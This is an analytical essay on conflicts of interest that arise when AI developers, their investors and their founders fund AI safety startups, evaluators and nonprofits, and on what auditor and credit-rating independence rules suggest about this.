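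A developer may also invest to secure its supply of safety tools, since a small vendor can run out of money, or a competitor can buy it and stop serving other developers. Evidence of this motive would be a supply contract signed with the share purchase, guaranteed testing capacity, or a right to match any offer for the vendor. For this motive to apply, the developer would also have to use the product itself. A contract alone would normally be enough if there were several good suppliers, so this motive is most plausible for scarce skills such as interpretability.

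If a developer invests to increase demand for its models, the important users are its own customers. It might back several competing vendors, since it would not much mind which one won, but it would want their products to work well with its models. This motive is clear in part of the portfolio of the Anthology Fund, which Anthropic runs with Menlo. According to AIM Research, the fund looks for startups that either build on Anthropic's model Claude or work on fundamental problems in AI. The first group are Anthropic's customers as well as its investments. Goodfire seems to belong to the second group, where the benefit to Anthropic's sales is much less direct.

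Some corporations buy shares in a startup to get an option to buy the whole company later. Benson and Ziedonis (2010), in *Corporate Venture Capital And The Returns To Acquiring Portfolio Companies*, found that one in five startups bought by 61 leading corporate investors between 1987 and 2003 was already in the buyer's portfolio. Those purchases destroyed value for the buyers' shareholders, although the same corporations did well when they bought other startups. Benson and Ziedonis suspect that the losses came from overconfidence or from managers pursuing their own interests. A right of first refusal would be the clearest sign that an investor wants the option to buy the company, and no safety vendor discussed here has published one.

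Access to a startup's staff is valuable in a field with few specialists. De Bettignies and Chemla argue in *Corporate Venture Capital* that when a startup fails, a corporate investor is better placed than an ordinary venture fund to profit from rehiring its founders. According to Menlo Ventures, Goodfire's early team included Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah, now a co-founder of Anthropic. An investor that wanted to hire a startup's staff would care more about the people than the product and would stay close to the startup even if its business was failing. Hiring them after a failure would be good evidence of this motive, but it would come years after the investment.

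A company that invests for reputation needs people to know about the investment, so it would want its name in the announcement, a quotation from a senior executive and perhaps a date that suits its own publicity. Anthropic got the first two in Goodfire's 2025 round. But publicity can't have been the main aim of investors that went unnamed. Goodfire's 2024 announcement didn't name Anthropic, the Anthology Fund's partner, and Alice's announcement didn't name Samsung Electronics or SentinelOne, which may have invested.

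SentinelOne might instead have been hedging. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) cites reporting that companies are moving security budgets from older software, including SentinelOne's, to AI tools. Masulis and Nahata describe corporations that invest in technologies that threaten their own products, so that they gain if those technologies succeed. Neither SentinelOne nor Alice has confirmed or explained the investment.

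A sincere wish to reduce risk is the hardest motive to establish, because a safer product is often easier to sell. Evidence for it has to come from cases where safety and profit conflict. A sincere investor would want competitors to use the startup's tools too, so it would not ask for exclusive rights. It would let the startup publish unwelcome findings and keep supporting it afterwards. A sincere investor might still buy shares instead of making a grant, since it can use any money it gets back to fund another safety project.

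### What developers have said

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's investment in Goodfire by calling interpretability "a critical foundation for the responsible development of powerful AI". The statement is consistent with sincere concern about safety, but also with wanting a better reputation or tools for Anthropic's own products. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* promised research projects with frontier model developers. This is compatible with the knowledge and supply motives, though Goodfire did not name the developers.

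OpenAI has mostly backed companies that defend people against misuse of AI rather than companies that inspect its models. In November 2025, it led a $15 million seed round for Red Queen Bio, which aims to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons. It had backed Valthos, another biosecurity startup, a month earlier, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to increase the "resilience of the overall ecosystem" and would consider similar investments.

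Kwon's reason can be read equally well as concern for the public or as a complement argument. OpenAI can sell more capable models if society can withstand their misuse, and a serious biological attack involving AI would very probably bring strict regulation. The structure of the deal is slightly more informative than the quotation. More than a third of the units that MacMillan and colleagues surveyed did not lead investments, so OpenAI took a larger role than many corporate investors do. Its money could also substantially affect the startup's chances of survival, because this was a seed round.

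Red Queen Bio plans to map biological threats that AI makes possible and prepare medical countermeasures, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI leads $15 million seed in Red Queen Bio for AI biosecurity*. A press release from the law firm Goodwin (2025) says the company also works with frontier developers, so OpenAI may also have invested to secure a supplier. But the countermeasures would protect people from misuse of any company's models. Competitors would therefore benefit too, which is some evidence that OpenAI was not simply buying an advantage for itself.

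Several kinds of investor have backed Adaptive Security, which helps businesses resist deepfakes and AI-written scams. The OpenAI Startup Fund and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $43 million round in 2025, which TechRadar's *OpenAI just made its first major cybersecurity investment* described as OpenAI's first in cybersecurity. Both invested again in an $81 million round that December, joined by the venture arms of Nvidia, Capital One and Citi, according to Cooley's *Adaptive Security Raises $81 Million Series B* (2025). The law firm's notice includes no explanation of the investors' motives. Banks are frequent targets of fraud and could want to use the product themselves, while Nvidia sells more chips if businesses feel safe using AI. OpenAI's second investment suggests that it wanted more than short-term publicity.

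The Anthology Fund took part in a $40 million round for RunSybil in March 2026. RunSybil, co-founded by OpenAI's first security hire, sells AI agents that break into a company's software to find weaknesses (Goldman, 2026, *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*). Knowledge, demand and access to scarce staff could all explain the fund's interest.

These motives may also disappear when the people who held them leave. A third of active corporate venture units had closed or gone dormant within three years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Steer Clear of Corporate Venture Capital Pitfalls*. The corporation still owns the shares after the unit closes, and the managers who take them over may care only about the price.

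### Selling remedies for one's own risks

Developers sell tools to protect computers from break-ins that their own models can help criminals carry out. In September 2026, Dotan and colleagues objected to "buying solutions from the people who caused the problem". They say cyber-defence is set to become a major line of business for OpenAI and Anthropic, and point out that public alarm about AI is good for sales. According to reporting they cite, the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model that spring led to a rush for defensive tools.

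The reply is that developers know these risks best, because they can test a model's abilities before anyone else has access to it and can see how people try to misuse it. Anthropic published a report on such attempts in the same month. Customers also find the defensive tools useful. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the infrastructure company Modal, told Dotan and colleagues that Modal used frontier models to replace some of the work of expensive security consultants. Another founder said that continuous security monitoring had become affordable for the first time.

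A developer's superior knowledge is a better reason to involve it in defense than to let it profit, because it could share what it knows with independent security companies or give defenders free early access to a model. That knowledge gap also makes exaggeration harder to catch, since outsiders can't easily check a warning about an unreleased model. But if competitors' models had similar abilities, the threat would remain even if the developer stopped selling defensive tools. How much blame the developer deserves depends largely on whether its own release made attackers more capable than they would otherwise have been.

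The charge applies much more to the defensive products that developers sell than to their stakes in startups. Even if OpenAI supplied all of Red Queen Bio's $15 million and the investment rose tenfold, OpenAI would gain $135 million, about 0.3 percent of a year's revenue at the $40 billion annual rate that Dotan and colleagues report. Losing just 1 percent of its revenue to a serious incident would cost it $400 million. No sensible company would tolerate more danger for a stake that size. Sales of cyber-defence could eventually become large enough to create such an incentive, but some of the demand may be temporary. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the flaws these tools find are in older systems and need to be fixed only once.

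### Safetywashing

"Safetywashing", a word modelled on "greenwashing", means presenting something as a contribution to safety to win unearned trust. An investment is safetywashing only if three things are true: the investor presented it as a safety measure, it did little or nothing for safety, and the investor knew this or didn't care. Without the last condition, an honest investment in a startup that failed would count as deception. A profit motive is not enough to justify the charge, because a company can make money from a tool that reduces risk.

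Evidence for the second condition could be that the product does not work, that nobody uses it, or that customers mainly use it to make models more capable. Evidence for the third could be internal messages in which staff describe publicity as the purpose, or a developer that advertises its tie to a vendor while refusing to give the vendor the access it needs.

Anthropic's investment in Goodfire meets the first condition, given Amodei's statement. The second is debatable. Menlo promoted Goodfire's software partly for improving a model's performance, so some customers may buy it for reasons unrelated to safety, but the same methods could also help researchers find dangerous behaviour. The small size of the investment is suggestive at most, because Amodei's claim was about the value of the research, not the size of Anthropic's contribution, and Anthropic also funds its own interpretability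 research. There is no public evidence for the third condition.

OpenAI's investment in Red Queen Bio also meets the first condition, but the startup is too young for anyone to judge its effect. Adaptive Security already had more than 100 business customers when OpenAI invested, which suggests that its product has some value, though the product protects people from fraud and does not make OpenAI's models safer. None of these deals meets all three conditions on the public evidence, but this is only weak evidence of sincerity, because proof of what an investor knew would normally be in its private files. Developers could make their sincerity easier to judge by publishing what access they gave each vendor and whether the vendor's work changed a decision about a model.

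## Individuals who own shares in AI developers and fund safety work

Some people who own shares in AI developers also put money into safety vendors, or into nonprofits that assess AI. They have no products to sell, so most of the motives that apply to companies don't apply to them, but they can have far more at stake. Anthropic's holding in Goodfire is worth less than 0.01 percent of Anthropic, while an early investor in Anthropic may have most of their wealth in its shares.

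One person may also own part of a developer, hear its board's discussions and pay the nonprofit that grades it, roles that a company would usually split between departments. A company's directors answer to its shareholders, but a rich investor can spend money on anything, including criticism of the developer whose shares earned it. How serious the conflict is therefore depends on what the investor wants, which outsiders have to judge from what the investor says and does.

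### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in May 2021, according to Anthropic's announcement. He was also an early investor in DeepMind. According to the podcast Manifold, he helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on threats to humanity's survival.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. That day the Estonian business paper Деловые ведомости put Jaan Tallinn's assets at €15.5 billion (*Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic makes up most of his wealth, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinnal on potentsiaal jõuda maailma 100 rikkaima sekka. 2027. aastal*. If its share is two-thirds, a 1 percent fall in Anthropic's share price costs him about €100 million.

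Tallinn may also have been an observer on Anthropic's board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a mid-2026 article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, describes him as one. Investors' observer rights usually end when a company lists its shares, so it is unclear whether he still has the role.

Jaan Tallinn made his most recent investment in a safety vendor in November 2026, when his investment firm, Metaplanet, co-led a small round of $2.2 million for Sequent, a London startup that uses mathematical proof to show that software obeys its safety rules. In *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, Dina (2026) reports that engineers state a rule in plain language, for example that no user can withdraw more than their balance. An AI system then searches for a proof that the code always follows the rule, and a separate checker that uses no AI accepts or rejects each step of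 the proof.

Sequent grew out of a bug that its chief executive, Charles Cooper, accidentally introduced into the compiler for Vyper, a programming language for blockchain contracts. In July 2023, attackers used the bug to take more than $60 million from the exchange Curve and other projects. Curve is now Sequent's first paying customer. The startup will initially focus on blockchain contracts, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026).

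Tallinn's Anthropic shares matter little here, because Sequent examines its customers' code rather than frontier models. An owner would also struggle to bias the results, since the checker works mechanically. People still have to choose which rules to prove, and a proof of the wrong rule could give false assurance. His shares would matter more if Sequent began to certify code written by Anthropic's models.

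### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Tallinn has said he invested in companies whose technology he fears partly to gain influence. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, which reported that he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups. By then he thought the plan had failed, because people in the industry worried in private but avoided public steps that would address the danger.

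The second reason is to raise money for safety work. *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, describes Tallinn's policy as "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". A critic in the discussion objected that investing can look like endorsing the company and makes it socially harder to speak out against it later.

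Tallinn largely accepted the first point. Another potential investor had turned Anthropic down for that reason, and the same worry had made Tallinn hesitate. But he could not see that the world would be better if he had declined. He also argued that any improvement to his policy must account for how easily prominent AI founders can raise money.

If other investors would have filled the round anyway, Tallinn's refusal would have changed little about Anthropic, and someone else would have made the profit. The critic conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised the money elsewhere. But a company with plenty of willing investors has little need to listen to any one of them, which undermines the hope of influencing it by investing. The worry about endorsement also remains, because a well-known advocate of AI safety lends a developer credibility that an ordinary venture fund can't, and this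 may help it recruit staff who care about safety.

Tallinn said the policy works poorly if dangerous AI arrives very soon, and called his inability to sell shares "a big constraint to my philanthropy". Anthropic's listing should ease that constraint, although early shareholders normally have to wait some months before selling.

Tallinn's conduct is evidence against the second point, that investors find it harder to criticise. In December 2026, about two weeks after the listing, he told the BBC that he expected extinction within a few years if humans do not keep AI under control. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called for a halt to training and described a government decision to stop the release of an advanced Anthropic model as a step in the right direction.

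A halt would very probably lower Anthropic's share price, because much of that price presumably rests on models the company has yet to build. A cynic could still argue that a halt would suit Anthropic's shareholders, since Tallinn would let companies keep selling current models during a moratorium and today's leaders would face no newer rivals. The BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules on similar grounds. Support for blocking one of Anthropic's own models is even harder to explain as self-interest than support for a halt.

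Tallinn's outspokenness is weaker evidence of how freely the people he funds can speak. As a billionaire, he can risk annoying Anthropic, but a small nonprofit that he funds might worry about annoying him.

### Eric Schmidt and developer staff

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, took part in Anthropic's Series A in 2021 and Goodfire's Series B in 2026. He made most of his fortune from Google, whose parent company owns Google DeepMind. If he has kept his Anthropic shares, he is a common owner of Anthropic and Goodfire, but there is no public information on whether he has kept them or on the size of his Goodfire stake.

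Schmidt has no known seat on Goodfire's board and was one of at least nine investors in the round. Goodfire mainly sells tools, so the tie matters less than it would if Goodfire published judgements for outsiders to rely on.

According to a press report, an Anthropic co-founder owns shares in the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents and certifies them against a safety standard it helped write. This tie is more sensitive than Schmidt's because outsiders rely on the company's certificates. The size of the stake is not public, and neither company has documented the holding in a filing.

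These individuals probably have far more money at stake in the AI developer than in the safety companies they fund. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to listing documents cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* estimates that the listing raised the value of each holding to about $20 billion. If a co-founder had paid $100,000 for shares in a certifier and they rose a hundredfold, the gain would be about $10 million, or 0.05 percent of the value of the Anthropic holding.

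A co-founder in that position would lose far more from damage to Anthropic's reputation than from damage to the certifier's. The co-founder therefore has a reason to want lenient findings about Anthropic, but would have almost no power to get them with $100,000 of shares. Influence would have to come through advice, introductions to customers, or the certifier's wish to keep a prominent backer. A certifier that also insures the products it approves has a financial reason to resist that influence.

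A check for developer ownership would miss personal stakes like these unless it also covered senior staff, because Anthropic would not appear on the certifier's shareholder register. Former staff can raise the same problem, because they often keep their shares when they leave. Some of the unnamed angels in Goodfire's rounds may work or have worked for developers.

### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

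A donor gets no shares in a nonprofit, but the nonprofit may still depend on the donor's fortune. The largest example in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which recommends grants and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who is also listed as a board member, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient has supplied 30 to 40 percent of all tracked funding for AI safety research.

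Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic and is a former observer on its board. In early 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

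The transfer removes the couple's personal gain, but if the nonprofit sells the shares to pay for grants, a higher Anthropic share price would mean more money for the causes it supports. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, alleges that the shares went to the couple's Good Ventures Foundation and grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass concludes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, depends on Anthropic's success and is effectively on its payroll.

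Neither the couple nor their spokesman has confirmed where the shares went, and the conclusion about METR goes too far in any case. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, but METR has since sought other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts. Even a nonprofit that did rely on such a donor would have little reason to protect the share price, because offending the donor would be a much larger risk. If a nonprofit received $5 million a year from someone whose whole fortune was in Anthropic, and published a report that lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent, it would lose $50,000 if the donor cut every grant by 1 percent, but $5 million if the donor took offence and stopped giving.

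A grantee therefore has much more reason to fear displeasing the donor than a fall in the share price. Moskovitz has made it fairly clear that he would welcome some criticism. He told the Times in a statement that the couple had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

Moskovitz doesn't choose every grant, however, and people at Coefficient have close links to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Joe Carlsmith, who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, followed that November to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Even without thinking about the share price, grantmakers who hope for a similar job, or whose friends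 work at Anthropic, could be reluctant to fund its harshest critics.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but said that no mechanism existed to prevent such influence. The second claim is too strong, because Coefficient Giving has a *Conflict of Interest Policy* that applies to all its staff, and it acknowledges there that many of them have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. A policy for current staff can deal with a grantmaker whose spouse works at Anthropic, but it is less suited to a founder who has left and whose former colleagues still make the decisions.

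### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's co-founders could soon become major funders of AI safety. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, Fortune (2026) reported. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes the pledge as 80 percent of their equity and adds that the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares. The difference between wealth and equity is probably small for people whose fortunes are mostly Anthropic stock.

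At $20 billion each, the seven hold about $140 billion, 80 percent of which is $112 billion. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a much lower figure, and several of its other numbers also need correcting or updating.

| Figure in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* | Correction or update |
|---|---|
| Coefficient has given $336 million | The article first describes this as AI safety funding since 2017, then as grants to all causes since 2011. Both can't be right, because Coefficient also funds other causes. |
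| The founders' pledge is worth $37.8 billion | Holdings of $14 billion each in October 2026 implied $78 billion, and their value at the listing implies $112 billion. |
| The pledge is about seven times Coefficient's giving | $37.8 billion is about 112 times $336 million. "Seven times" would fit total giving of $5.4 billion. |
| Redwood Research's revenue fell to $22,060 in 2024 | Redwood, a nonprofit AI safety lab, had a $36 million Coefficient grant by September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. |

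The corrections strengthen the article's main argument that much of the field's money comes from a few fortunes. Redwood recovered through one very large grant. The pledge could concentrate funding far more. If the founders gave $112 billion over 20 years and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year from them. Coefficient's $336 million since 2017 averages less than $40 million a year.

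The pledge names no recipients, so most of the money may go to causes other than AI safety. Some of it will probably pass through Coefficient Giving. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls the organisation a favourite of Anthropic executives and says observers expect it to be one of two main channels for new AI wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Anthropic's employees also plan to give away billions.

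Safety nonprofits have depended on a single fortune before. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in Anthropic, collapsed in 2022, ending about $32 million a year in AI safety grants. Transformer notes that some recipients also faced demands to return money, which would be unlikely with donations from legitimately earned Anthropic shares. But a fall in Anthropic's share price could shrink the budgets of many nonprofits at once.

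The pledge reduces the founders' personal interest in Anthropic's value but doesn't remove it. Each would keep about $4 billion at the listing price, and a founder who cares about a cause would also want the pledged $16 billion to grow. Founders who still run Anthropic would pay some of the people who assess it, and they have more reason than an outside investor to resent a damaging report. They could limit this conflict of interest by giving the money to an independent body and having no say in its grants.

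### SaferAI's ratings of Anthropic

It is hard to tell whether such ties affect an assessor's findings, as in the case of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn is its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and gives input on the rating method. SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear safety, and Anthropic consistently comes first.

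The article also reports three downgrades for Anthropic, but the scores it gives show only two, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the "equivalent" of 1.7. The word "equivalent" suggests that SaferAI changed its scale, so part of the second fall may come from a new method rather than worse conduct by Anthropic.

The lower scores are evidence that SaferAI is independent enough to publish criticism of a company in which its main funder has a fortune. It gave Anthropic an unflattering 1.7 out of 5.

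But SaferAI could lower Anthropic's score and still have a constant bias in its favor. Suppose Anthropic deserves 1.9 and a competitor deserves 2.0, but SaferAI unconsciously adds 0.3 to Anthropic's score. Anthropic gets 2.2 and comes first. If it then weakens its safety policy enough to deserve 1.6, SaferAI lowers its score to 1.9. The downgrade is the right size, but the score is still 0.3 too high. When every company scores badly, Anthropic may also care more about its ranking than its score, because customers and job applicants choose between companies.

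First place isn't evidence of bias either, since Anthropic may manage risk better than its competitors. Tallinn may also have backed Anthropic because he thought it the most careful developer, and SaferAI because it shared his idea of what careful means. SaferAI's criteria could then favour Anthropic even if nobody at SaferAI considered Tallinn's shares. An adviser from Anthropic might have a similar effect by suggesting criteria that reflect the company's approach.

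Assessors without these ties could provide a better test by applying SaferAI's published criteria to the same companies, ideally with the names removed. If Anthropic still came first, biased scoring would probably not be the reason, though the choice of criteria could still favour it. The Future of Life Institute's scorecard is a poor check because Tallinn co-founded the institute.

According to the article, which includes no response from SaferAI, the organization has no published policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Readers could judge the ties for themselves if SaferAI published the share of its budget that comes from Tallinn and what the Anthropic adviser may see or change before a rating comes out.

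## What independence requires of an assessor

Tallinn's Anthropic shares create a conflict of interest for SaferAI, which is a reason to doubt its ratings. The low scores SaferAI gave Anthropic are a reason to trust the ratings, because they are evidence against bias in Anthropic's favor. Both reasons can hold, since an assessor can have a conflict of interest or a bias without having both.

A conflict of interest exists when other people rely on someone's judgement and that person has a separate interest that could sway it. An evaluator who owns shares in the developer under test has a conflict before running any tests, and still has it if every result turns out to be correct. Pointing out the conflict is therefore not an accusation of bias. An honest record doesn't remove the conflict either, because the same interest could sway the next judgement, when more money may be involved.

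### Independence in fact and in appearance

The SEC (2021), which regulates US securities markets, requires auditors under Rule 2-01 to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". They must be unbiased and have no ties that would lead an informed outsider to suspect bias. Auditors fail the rule's general test if they are incapable of "objective and impartial judgment", or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they are.

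The appearance test is useful because nobody can observe bias directly, and people often don't notice their own. Bias can affect many of an evaluator's decisions when testing an AI model, including which tasks to set, how long to keep trying to draw out a dangerous ability, and how to score an ambiguous answer. An evaluator who stops after three days may honestly report finding nothing, when two more days might have revealed the ability.

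The test for independence imagines a well-informed outsider, whose knowledge can help or hurt the assessor. Someone who has read only that a developer "backed" a testing firm may suspect too much, because the stake could be half a percent. A well-informed outsider would know the size of the stake, but also about any side contract, consultation rights or promised follow-on investment. These terms are private for most AI safety vendors, so no real outsider can apply the test properly to them.

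Avoiding the appearance of a conflict can be expensive for assessors. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to minimise any "real or perceived" conflict with METR's work. She would have given them up sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her donate them. In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to give away 80 percent of the shares. The pledge removed most of her personal gain from a rise in OpenAI's value, but an auditor in her position would not have met Rule 2-01 until selling the shares.

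An assessor can also lack independence without having a conflict of interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) requires that evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies computing power, data and model access. It also requires that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and keep working over time.

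Kenya's AI Safety Institute had some of this independence in a joint test of AI agents in 2025. Its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. But Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure were at most partially independent.

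### Who owns whom

If an assessor or its staff own part of a developer, they have a direct reason to be lenient, because their wealth rises and falls with the developer's. For example, if an evaluator holds $2 million of a developer's shares and publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 1 percent, the evaluator loses $20,000.

If the developer owns part of the assessor instead, the assessor gains nothing when the developer's value rises. Any pressure must come from the developer's votes and other rights, or from the assessor's hope of more investment. The developer also has a slight reason to want rigorous work, since its shares in the assessor would lose value if customers stopped trusting the results. That reason is very weak when the stake is worth a tiny fraction of the developer's own value, as Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is.

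An investor that owns shares in both a developer and its assessor, such as a venture fund, may have much more at stake in the developer. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of the developer's shares and $50 million of the assessor's. If the assessor's report cuts the developer's value by 1 percent, the fund loses $10 million, a fifth of its stake in the assessor. The fund would still need some way to influence the assessor, and the evaluators who run the tests may not know what else their investors own.

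A developer's rival may also own part of the assessor, which raises the concern that the assessor will be too harsh. If Google owned 15 percent of a company that tested OpenAI's models, OpenAI could dismiss even accurate criticism as a competitor's work. If an assessor tests several developers and sells shares to one of them, outsiders have reason to suspect it of leniency towards that shareholder and harshness towards the shareholder's competitors.

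### Ties without shares

A developer that owns no shares in an assessor may still be its largest customer. Evaluators disagree about whether to accept such payments. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, generally charges the organisations it works for a fair market price because, it argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a lasting evaluation industry has to pay its evaluators properly. It refuses fees that depend on an evaluation's outcome, and any grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in an organisation take no part in evaluating it.

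Under its policy, Apollo can earn revenue from developers but cannot let them buy its shares. The ban on outcome-based fees removes the crudest incentive, a bonus for a clean result, but a fixed fee can still influence an assessor that wants the developer to hire it again.

Free computing credits are worth money too. Developers normally charge by the amount of text their models process, so an assessor that runs thousands of tests would otherwise face a large bill. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as under the assessor's control, because the donor can't take it back during the funded period. They treat a provider's credits as only partly under the assessor's control. On that view, $1 million in credits that a developer can cancel at any time creates a stronger tie than $1 million in cash that the assessor already holds. The difference is much smaller once the grant runs out.

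Access dependence, an assessor's reliance on a developer's continued permission to examine its models, works similarly, even if the developer makes no threats. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who depend on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even without explicit censorship.

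Individual evaluators may also hope to work for the developer one day, or have friends who already do. Barnes wrote that many researchers and developer staff, herself included, had felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a small circle. She attributed this partly to confidentiality agreements and partly to the informal power of developers, who can respond to criticism by being less keen to collaborate or even by "making life harder for your colleagues or collaborators". A rule about an assessor's ownership or income would not address that kind of pressure.

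Donations belong on the list as well, chiefly because a nonprofit may fear offending a major donor.

### Limits that bind auditors and rating agencies

Like AI assessors, auditors and credit rating agencies (which grade how likely borrowers are to repay) judge companies on behalf of people who can't easily check the work. The laws that govern them don't apply to AI assessors, whose own standards are only now emerging, but they show where legislators have set limits on ownership. The EU's thresholds for rating agencies are in EU Monitor's summary, *Regulation 2009/1060*, and in the text of Article 6a published by ESMA, the European regulator that supervises the agencies.

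| Tie | Threshold | Consequence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor holds shares in its client | "any direct investment" | Auditor is not independent | SEC |
| Client holds shares in its auditor | "any direct investment" | Auditor is not independent | SEC |
| Client's officers or directors hold shares in its auditor | "more than 5%" of the auditor's equity | Auditor is not independent | SEC |
| One investor holds shares in a rating agency and in a company it rates | 5 percent or more of each | Agency must disclose it | EU Monitor |
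| One investor holds shares in a rating agency and in a company it rates | 10 percent or more of each | Agency may not rate the company | EU Monitor |
| One investor holds shares in two rating agencies | "5 % or more" of each | Investor may not hold both stakes | ESMA |

American rules ban an accounting firm from directly holding even one share in a company it audits. The ban also covers anyone who works on the audit and their immediate family. Unsolicited gifts and inheritances are an exception, but the recipient must sell within 30 days of being able to. Indirect holdings are banned only if they are material.

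Under a separate provision, an auditor isn't independent if the client "has, or has agreed to acquire, any direct investment in the accounting firm". This is the closest parallel to a developer buying shares in its assessor. It would forbid a purchase of any size, and it applies as soon as the client agrees to buy.

The rules are looser for a client's managers. An Anthropic co-founder reportedly owns shares in the AI Underwriting Company. If that company certified Anthropic's products under rules like these, and the co-founder was an Anthropic officer or director, the stake would break this provision only if it exceeded 5 percent. A smaller stake combined with a close working relationship could still fail the general test.

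Rule 2-01 also covers investments made through a fund. It treats an auditor's stake in a client as direct if the auditor "supervises or participates in the intermediary's investment decisions". Applying the same test to a developer's holdings in an assessor would settle how to treat the Anthology Fund, whose shares would count as Anthropic's if Anthropic helps choose the startups.

The European thresholds for a common owner are percentages of both companies, which works badly when one company is enormous. A fund with 40 percent of an assessor and 4 percent of a developer would fall below the 5 percent threshold for the developer, even if the developer were Anthropic, where 4 percent would be worth $15.2 billion at the Series G valuation of $380 billion. A fund with 10 percent of a $20 million assessor and 10 percent of a $50 million developer would cross both thresholds with holdings worth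 $7 million in total.

However, rating agencies have a broader duty that doesn't depend on a percentage. They must identify conflicts that may influence analysts' judgements, then either eliminate them or manage and disclose them. The version of the regulation published by EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's law database, lists failure to do so as an infringement.

The restriction on holding shares in two rating agencies keeps second opinions useful, because investors learn less from comparing two ratings if the same shareholder can influence both agencies. Mozilla Ventures has backed both Galtea and Fiddler AI. An equivalent rule would affect it only if it held at least 5 percent of each company and outsiders relied on both companies' findings.

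European law also tries to shield rating analysts from commercial pressure. They may not negotiate fees with the companies they rate, and their agency may not tie their pay to the revenue it gets from those companies. A lead analyst may not follow the same company for more than four years. The agency still has a reason to please a large customer, but the analyst has less of one. These rules would be hard to copy in a ten-person testing startup whose founder both runs the evaluations and negotiates the contracts.

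Both sets of rules also restrict job moves. An analyst may not take a key management position at a rated company within six months of issuing a rating. If an analyst leaves to join that company, the agency must review the analyst's relevant work from the previous two years. In the United States, a member of an audit team generally must spend at least a year away from the audit before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client, or the accounting firm loses its independence.

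### Half a percent of the shares, or 60 percent of the revenue

Suppose a developer owns 0.5 percent of an assessor worth $200 million and has no board seat. The developer has already spent its $1 million and can't demand it back, win a vote or choose the chief executive. Unless the deal includes other rights or a contract, an informed outsider would probably regard the tie as weak. The American audit rule would still disqualify the assessor, though the stake is far below the European thresholds.

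Suppose the developer owns no shares but supplies 60 percent of an assessor's revenue. The assessor takes in $10 million a year, spends $9 million and has $5 million in the bank. If the developer leaves, revenue falls to $4 million and the assessor loses $5 million a year. It must cut its costs by more than half, find new customers or run out of money within a year.

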